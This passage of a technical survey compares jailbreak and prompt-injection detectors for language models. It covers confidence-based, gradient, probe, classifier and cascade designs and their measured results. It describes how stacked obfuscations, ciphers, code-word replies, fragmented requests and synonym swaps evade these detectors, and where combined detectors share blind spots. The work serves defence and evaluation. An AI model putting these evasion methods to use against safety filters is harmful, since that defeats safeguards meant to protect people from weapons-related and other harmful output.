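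A second comparison, using PAIR prompts and Vicuna-7B, reports an accuracy of 97% for FrameShield, 91% for JBShield, 75% for Llama Guard and 3% for GradSafe. These figures probably don't come from the same mix of prompts. The paper also reports F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. If every test prompt is an attack, a detector with accuracy $a$ has an F1 of $2a/(1+a)$. Llama Guard and GradSafe fit this formula, but FrameShield has an F1 of 0.86 where the formula gives 0.98. FrameShield's accuracy therefore seems to include harmless prompts, while the figures for Llama Guard and GradSafe seem to cover only attacks.

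Since FrameShield ignores the goal as far as possible, a harmless request in a typical jailbreak frame could score about as high as a harmful one. A stack of two frames might be easier to detect than either frame alone. The effect of an encoding inside a frame is less predictable, because the encoding adds a third factor that the training pairs did not vary. Farzam and colleagues leave the study of more than two factors to future work.

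### Confidence in the first token

A model uses its hidden states to compute a probability for every possible next token. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, detect jailbreaks from the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They found that the model's confidence in that token was usually lower after a jailbreak than after a harmless prompt, possibly because the tendency to answer conflicts with the tendency to refuse.

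Their method, Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the prompt. This raises the model's confidence more on harmless prompts than on jailbreaks. The detector then computes

$$P = \max_v \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}},$$

where $z_v$ is the logit for token $v$ and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. It flags the prompt if $P$ falls below a threshold.

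The temperature can change which of two prompts looks more certain. Suppose one prompt gives three tokens logits of 10, 9 and 1, and another gives them 10, 8 and 8. At a temperature of 1, the top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79, so the second prompt looks more certain. At 2, they are 0.62 and 0.58, so the first does. Chen and colleagues chose the temperature for each model using training data.

FJD adds almost no delay, because the model has to compute these probabilities anyway. Processing a set of harmless prompts took 396 seconds with FJD and 394 without it. SmoothLLM, which makes ten slightly altered copies of each prompt and compares the replies, took 1,568 seconds. FJD can also work with a closed model if the provider reports token probabilities.

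### Different detectors, different failures

Chen and colleagues compared FJD with a perplexity filter, SmoothLLM and GradSafe. GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant reply and checks whether the resulting gradient resembles the gradients from known harmful prompts.

The results use AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random attack a more suspicious score than a random harmless prompt. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A value near 0 means that the detector ranks almost every attack as less suspicious than the harmless prompts. The table shows results with Vicuna-7B as the protected model:

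| Attack | Perplexity | SmoothLLM | GradSafe | FJD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| AutoDAN | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| PAIR | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cipher with worked examples | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| ROT13 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Base64 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instructions not to refuse | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| First combination | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

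No detector was best against every attack. Perplexity worked almost perfectly on odd strings and ROT13, where FJD was weaker, but it scored fluent instructions as less suspicious than nearly all harmless prompts. SmoothLLM handled those instructions well but did little better than chance on the cipher with examples.

GradSafe has an AUC of 0.90 on PAIR, but Farzam and colleagues report a detection rate of only 3% for the same model and type of attack. The prompts may differ, but a detector can also generally score attacks above harmless prompts and still miss nearly all of them if its threshold is too high.

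The last row comes from stacked attacks. The test includes three combinations, whose names match those used by Wei and colleagues. If they are the same, the first combines Base64 with an instruction about how the reply must begin and another that discourages refusal. This table compares Base64 alone with that combination for all six protected models:

| Protected model | GradSafe | FJD |
|---|---|---|
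| Llama 2 7B | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.98 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.94 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.81 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.80 → 0.64 | 0.91 → 0.77 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.55 → 0.94 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.61 → 0.87 | 0.63 → 0.91 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.85 → 0.99 |

Stacking made both detectors worse on three models and better on the other three. Even within Vicuna, they did worse on one size and better on the other. A detector's performance on one protected model is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another.

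On the Llama models, GradSafe does much worse when the layers of the attack are combined than when any one is used alone. It scored at least 0.89 against Base64 alone, the instructions not to refuse alone, and each of three instructions about the reply's opening alone. Against the combination, it scored 0.63 on the 7B model and about chance on the 13B model.

Perplexity's AUC fell from about 0.92 on Base64 to 0.003 on the combined attack for all six models, probably because the fluent instructions diluted the encoded text. A filter could also flag unusually low perplexity, but the attacks share a fixed template, so it might catch little beyond that template.

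In a stacked attack, one method can offset another's effect on first-token confidence. Without FJD's added instruction, first-token confidence on Vicuna-7B detected Base64 attacks with an AUC of 0.85. The AUC was only 0.03 to 0.34 for attacks that dictate the reply's opening words, presumably because they make the first token easy to predict. It was 0.09 when the two methods were combined, so the dictated opening seems to have outweighed the uncertainty that Base64 caused. FJD's instruction raised the AUC for the combined attack to 0.77.

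The harmless prompts in these tests were ordinary questions and tasks, so the AUCs don't measure whether a detector can tell a harmful stacked prompt from a harmless one with the same layers of obfuscation. All six models also date from 2023. An adaptive attacker with full access to Vicuna-7B and FJD reduced FJD's AUC to 0.48, but the AUC stayed at about 0.9 against attacks developed on other models and tried on Vicuna.

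## Checking replies and combining detectors

TrajGuard follows a reply through the protected model's hidden states. A detector can also check the text of the reply, which requires no access to the model's internals. This can work against stacked attacks because the prompt's obfuscation often doesn't carry over to the reply. If a user translates the library question into German and applies ROT13, the model may answer "Samstags von 10 bis 16 Uhr" (Saturdays from 10 am to 4 pm). A detector that works in German can check that reply even if it can't decode ROT13.

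### What a reply reveals

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran six detectors against ten attacks, using 417 harmful requests and seven protected models. They recorded separately how often each detector flagged the prompts and the replies. One of the attacks, CodeChameleon, is a stack. It encodes the request, presents it as a programming task and includes a function that reverses the encoding. The table shows how two of the detectors did against it:

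| Protected model | Attack success with no detector | OpenAI's moderation service (prompts / replies flagged) | Llama Guard (prompts / replies flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 10% / 59% | 39% / 85% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54% | 1% / 53% | 39% / 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 5% / 24% | 56% / 61% |
| Vicuna 7B | 12% | 2% / 19% | 35% / 43% |

A detection rate for replies means little without the attack success rate, because replies to failed attacks are often refusals or nonsense, which don't need flagging. OpenAI's service flagged almost none of the prompts sent to GPT-4-Turbo but about half of the replies, and about half of the attacks had succeeded. On Llama 2 7B, where only 19% of the attacks worked, Xin and colleagues found that Llama Guard flagged more prompts (54%) than replies (34%).

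Attackers can also ask the model to disguise its reply. A detector that decodes Base64 can still read a Base64 reply, but code words are harder to deal with. If a user tells the model to write "bakery" for "library" and "bread" for "open", the reply "The bakery has bread from ten to four" looks like a remark about a bakery. Only someone who has seen the prompt can tell that it gives the library's opening hours.

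A reply can also be harmless by itself and still serve a harmful purpose, for example when an attacker asks about a dangerous process one ordinary step at a time. In that case, a detector would need to examine several exchanges together.

### Training classifiers from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) check both prompts and replies. They are based on a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the system should block or allow. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, restrict advice on purifying controlled chemicals but allow explanations of school chemistry.

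A language model without refusal training wrote requests for each rule, along with harmful and harmless replies. Sharma and colleagues then translated and paraphrased this text, changed the surrounding instructions and applied known jailbreak techniques. Some examples combined several of these changes. They also had a model write new attacks based on descriptions of known ones, and added ordinary harmless text to limit false alarms.

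The system uses one classifier trained on prompts and another trained on replies. The prompt classifier is also trained to block attempts to set up a code that would make the reply unreadable without the prompt. After each token, the reply classifier updates its estimate of how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if that score crosses a threshold. This lets users see the reply as the model writes it.

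Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across the questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it would have been unusable as a product. The most successful participants mostly exploited the grading. Some reworded questions until they sounded harmless, and others got long answers that scored points by covering many topics.

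Sharma and colleagues also reran a random sample of the participants' prompts with different parts of the system switched on. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's refusal training alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The reply classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the refusal training and the prompt classifier.

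### A test on composed attacks

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical system to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet from requests about chemical weapons. They tested it on attacks made from published jailbreaks, new techniques and text transformations such as ciphers and translations. They removed prompts that could not get a harmful answer even from a model without refusal training, so the detector got no credit for blocking attacks too garbled to work.

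The most demanding part of the test used 5,681 prompts built from techniques and transformations that had not been used to augment the training data. The classifiers cut the success rate of these attacks from 86% to under 5%. This is some of the strongest evidence that a trained detector can handle unfamiliar composed attacks, although the result pools all the combinations and does not compare them with single transformations.

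Training on more types of transformation generally made the classifiers more robust. The reply classifiers also detected the unfamiliar attacks better than the prompt classifiers did, as one would expect if a new obfuscation method changes the prompt more than the reply.

The system refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 of the 5,000 in the sample, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. The system's rules covered only chemical weapons, and when Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false alarm rate was about 1.74%.

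### Reading the prompt and reply together

Further attacks exposed a weakness in checking prompts and replies separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a request into harmless-looking fragments for the model to reassemble, and others who had the model answer in riddles or code words. Some attackers stacked both methods, which left the prompt classifier with only fragments to check and the reply classifier with only disguised text.

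These attacks also made the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues took harmless science questions from GPQA Diamond and applied two attacks that combined fragments with disguised replies. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without either attack, but 32.3% and 49% under the two attacks. The difference between the attacks suggests that an attacker could keep looking for one that reduces accuracy less.

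Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then the prompt and reply together as the model writes. This lets it connect the bakery in the reply to the library in the prompt. It may also catch a fragmented request once the model starts assembling the fragments. They used an existing prompt classifier for this, without special training.

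The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair because a larger model checked every reply. Most of the later work in the paper reduces this overhead.

### A probe that runs inside the model

The cheapest detector in the new system is a probe, which reuses the hidden states that the protected model has already computed. For each token $t$, the probe multiplies the hidden states $\psi_t$ from all layers by learned weights $W$ and adds a constant $b$. During training, it averages the result over 16 tokens:

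$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\left(W^\top \psi_{t-k} + b\right).$$

A positive $\bar z_t$ means that the probe considers harm more likely than not. Averaging keeps one odd token from triggering an alarm.

Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful reply often begins with harmless sentences. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to flag ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each position in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$, so the positions that the probe already scores as harmful count most. This lets the probe score the harmless opening of a harmful reply as harmless with almost no penalty, and it heavily penalises confident false alarms in harmless exchanges.

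They estimate that a probe of this kind needs about 377,000 operations per token on a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many. On about 7,000 saved exchanges from red-teaming, the attack success rate with the probe was about 1.4%, almost as low as with a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

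The probe and the Haiku classifier worked better together than either did alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, which suggests that they made different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weighting for each pair using the test data, which slightly inflates the combinations' results, but equal weights did almost as well.

### Escalating suspicious exchanges

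Most traffic is harmless, so running an expensive detector on all of it wastes computing power. In a cascade, a cheap detector checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the cheap check costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and the cheap one escalates a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

Cunningham and colleagues first screened all traffic with a classifier about a third the size of the larger one and escalated about 10% of it. On average, this used about $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. They then replaced the smaller classifier with the probe, which uses almost no compute and escalated about 5.5% of traffic. That cut the total to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous figure.

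For escalated exchanges, the final system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

A cascade can only catch attacks that its first stage escalates, so the first threshold has to be low. A low threshold is acceptable because an unnecessary escalation uses some computing time but does not block the user.

For each version, paid red-teamers looked for ways to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. Cunningham and colleagues call such an attack a high-risk vulnerability. The computing costs below are relative to the older pair of classifiers:

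| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The evidence for the reduction in compute is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in security. If the final system were no more secure than the original pair, red-teamers would still have found this few vulnerabilities in it about 15% of the time. They found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts across the three newer systems combined, and chance alone would produce such a difference from the original less than 5% of the time. But this calculation treats all attempts as comparable, although the protected models, questions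 and payments changed between tests.

The paper contrasts the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The 0.073% in the table is a fairer comparison, because Cunningham and colleagues measured it on a system of the older type. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate versions.

No one in the paid programme found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered against either cascade. But outside the programme, experts using automated tools and considerable effort found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, another automated search, got past an Anthropic exchange classifier.

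### When detectors miss the same attacks

Suppose that three detectors each miss 30% of attacks, and that the system blocks a prompt if any of them flags it. An attack gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, the share that gets through is

$$0.3^3 = 0.027,$$

or 2.7%. If all three miss exactly the same attacks, the share is still 30%, and two of the detectors are useless.

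False alarms add up too. If three detectors each flag 1% of harmless prompts independently, together they flag $1 - 0.99^3 \approx 3\%$. A fair comparison would therefore lower a single detector's threshold until it also flags 3% of harmless prompts, since that change alone might catch many of the same extra attacks.

An operator could instead require two alarms out of three. With independent errors, false alarms would fall to about 0.03%, but the share of missed attacks would rise to

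$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 21.6\%.$$

Detectors often don't miss attacks independently, because one disguise can defeat several of them for the same reason. Suppose that a quarter of the attacks use a cipher that none of the three detectors can decode, and that each detector independently misses 6.7% of the other attacks. Each detector then misses 30% of all attacks, and the three together miss about 25%, almost all of which use the cipher.

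An attacker who notices this can use the cipher every time, which raises the joint miss rate to 100%. Stacking makes shared failures easier to find, because one layer might evade a statistical filter and another a guard classifier, so that the combined prompt evades both. Detectors are more likely to fail independently if they use different evidence, such as the prompt, the reply and the protected model's hidden states.

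### Caught by at least one detector

Xin and colleagues report that at least one of their six detectors could catch nearly every jailbreak technique they tested. This does not mean that running all six would be practical. They also tested the detectors on the 417 harmful requests in plain form and on 417 harmless requests about the same topics:

| Detector | Plain harmful requests flagged | Plain harmless requests flagged | Seconds per sample |
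|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |

Prompt Guard flagged every harmless request, so the attacks it caught don't show that it could recognise attacks. The main finding still holds without Prompt Guard's results, because o3, a general-purpose reasoning model, let through at most 9% of the samples for any combination of attack and protected model. It also flagged 14% of harmless requests and cost almost one cent per sample.

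Running the other five detectors and blocking every request that at least one of them flags would give a false alarm rate of about 36% on these requests if the detectors' errors were independent. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, the rate would be 14%, the same as for o3 alone. Xin and colleagues did not measure how much the errors overlapped or how many attacks all the detectors missed.

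Precision, the share of flags that are correct, was 88% for o3, but half of the test requests were harmful. In a service where one request in a thousand is harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.7%. That estimate is pessimistic for ordinary traffic because the harmless test requests were chosen to cover sensitive topics, such as the history of bomb technology.

The results also show that checking both the prompt and the reply with the same detector gives less protection than it would if the two checks missed samples independently. Against CodeChameleon on GPT-4-Turbo, Llama Guard missed 61% of prompts and 23% of replies. If those misses were independent, $0.61 \times 0.23 = 14\%$ of samples would get through both checks, but 21% did. Small differences between entries are weak evidence because some of the published figures are inconsistent. In one row, for example,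 Prompt Guard flagged every prompt, yet 57% passed.

### Testing combinations directly

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of detectors on the same attacks. They started with 19 attacks and chose five that worked well against undefended models. They applied these to 100 harmful requests, with a fixed number of attempts for each attack. A request counts as broken if any attempt succeeds, so the attack success rates are higher than they would be for a single attempt.

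The table shows attack success rates against Vicuna 7B with a perplexity filter, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, or both checking the prompt:

| Attack | No detector | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSN (odd string) | 93% | 1% | 60% | 1% |
| Adaptive (template and odd string) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression (instructions not to refuse) | 94% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
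| SequentialBreak (request hidden among other tasks) | 100% | 100% | 57% | 57% |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting, then a frame) | 91% | 94% | 94% | 86% |

On four of the five attacks, the pair did no better than the more effective of the two detectors. Combining them still helped because the more effective detector varied by attack. The perplexity filter stopped odd strings, which Prompt Guard often missed. Prompt Guard stopped the fixed instructions, which are worded normally, so a perplexity filter doesn't flag them.

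The Adaptive attack is a stack because it puts an odd string inside a long template. The template hid the string from the perplexity filter, as Mura and colleagues found with a similar attack, but Prompt Guard apparently recognised the template. Prompt Guard provided all the protection against this stack. The perplexity filter also added no protection against SequentialBreak.

ReNeLLM, which also stacks obfuscation methods, is the only attack against which the two detectors together did better than either one alone. Neither detector lowered the attack success rate by itself, but together they lowered it somewhat. This can happen because an attacker gets up to 80 attempts per request. Each detector may block many attempts and still miss one that works, while the two together block every attempt for some requests.

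Averaged over the five attacks and two protected models, Prompt Guard cut attack success by 54.0%, the perplexity filter by 19.2%, and the two together by 69.6%. Luo and Han also compared the quality of answers to ordinary instructions, which falls if a detector blocks those instructions. Prompt Guard lowered the quality score by 0.8%, the perplexity filter by 8.9%, and the two together by 9.1%. The perplexity filter therefore accounted for almost all of the combined loss in quality, although it reduced attack success less than Prompt Guard did.

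### Adding a check on the reply

Luo and Han also combined detectors that check prompts with detectors that check replies. They used Prompt Guard 2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard on the prompts, and Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on the exchanges. The table again gives attack success rates on Vicuna 7B. The last column is a rough prediction from multiplying the shares of attacks that survive each pair of detectors:

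| Attack | Prompt checks | Reply checks | Both stages | Prediction if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SequentialBreak | 19% | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| ReNeLLM | 48% | 11% | 4% | 6% |

Checking replies helped greatly against ReNeLLM, and the result is close to the prediction. It had no measurable effect against SequentialBreak, where the rise from 19% to 20% is within the random variation between runs. The attacks that passed the prompt checks seem to have passed the reply checks as well. On GPT-3.5, the reply checks did lower SequentialBreak's rate, from 21% to 16%, but independent misses would have given about 12%.

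SequentialBreak was generally difficult for detectors that check replies. Its success rate was 97% against Llama Guard 3 and still 53% against four such detectors combined. WildGuard provided most of the protection, lowering the rate to 65% on its own. The attack may be hard to detect because the harmful answer appears among answers to several harmless tasks, so it makes up only part of the reply.

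Luo and Han selected their combinations on older models, then tried three of them on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with a new set of 200 harmful requests. The combinations still cut attack success by 85% to 100%. However, the test used the same five attack methods, none of which adapted to the detectors.

### A 34-detector engine

When a system combines many detectors, most of them may not contribute. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes an open-source engine for detecting prompt injections. The paper appeared in April 2026, and a July revision added tests of the combined engine. Munirathinam developed the engine and ran these tests himself.

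One of its detectors looks for sudden changes in writing style but ignores texts shorter than 100 tokens. Munirathinam wrote 20 short attacks to exploit this limit. The style detector missed all 20, but the full engine of 34 detectors blocked them all. A trained classifier in the engine caught every one by itself, so the other detectors weren't needed to catch these attacks. With that classifier switched off, the engine blocked 14.

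Even a perfect score on 20 prompts is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 83%. The attacks also targeted only the style detector. An adaptive attacker who knew about the whole engine would try to evade the trained classifier too.

The engine did worse on 50 business documents, 30 of which contained reworded hidden instructions. With the trained classifier turned off, it caught 22 of the 30. The reported scores imply that it also flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. Neither test used stacked jailbreaks, so the results are relevant here only for what they show about combining detectors.

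Adding a detector that looks for variations on known attack phrases raised F1 from 0.033 to 0.378 on one public dataset, without adding false alarms. But on 339 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, it raised false alarms from 3 to 13. When Munirathinam then replaced the phrases the detector recognised with synonyms it didn't recognise, it went from detecting 19 of 20 attacks to detecting none.

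### Security, speed and usability

Wang and colleagues propose judging detectors on security, efficiency and usability together. They measure security by the attack success rate and the share of attacks that pass the detector, and efficiency by the delay and graphics memory use that the detector adds. They measure usability, which they call utility, by the false alarm rate. One combination of detectors is clearly better than another only if it improves at least one of these criteria without making the others worse.

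Luo and Han's three recommended combinations show how the criteria pull apart. The false alarm rates come from 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with GPT-5.4-mini as the protected model:

| Combination | Cut in attack success | Detector size (parameters) | Change in delay | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on prompts | 86.7% | 7.1 billion | −0.02 s | 1.2% |
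| Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard on prompts, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on replies | 94.6% | 35.1 billion | +0.48 s | 8.0% |
| As above, with a safety reminder added to the prompt and a third detector on replies | 97.4% | 43.1 billion | +2.16 s | 7.6% |

The smallest combination reduces attack success to 13.3% of its original level and the largest reduces it to 2.6%, but the largest has six times as many parameters and raises about six times as many false alarms. The smallest combination adds no delay on average, probably because the system saves time by not answering the prompts it blocks. None of the harmless prompts were disguised, so the false alarm rates do not measure how often these combinations would flag a harmless question written in Base64 or placed inside a story.

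The best choice depends on how much harm a missed attack could do. Two extra seconds per reply are hard to justify for an assistant that answers questions about a shop's products, but might be justified for a model that could help someone make a weapon. The delay also depends on whether a detector waits for the full reply or checks it during streaming, as Anthropic's classifiers do. Checking during streaming leaves less room for error in the surrounding software. During the red-teaming of the prototype, a fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the reply classifier had flagged a reply, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues found the fault.
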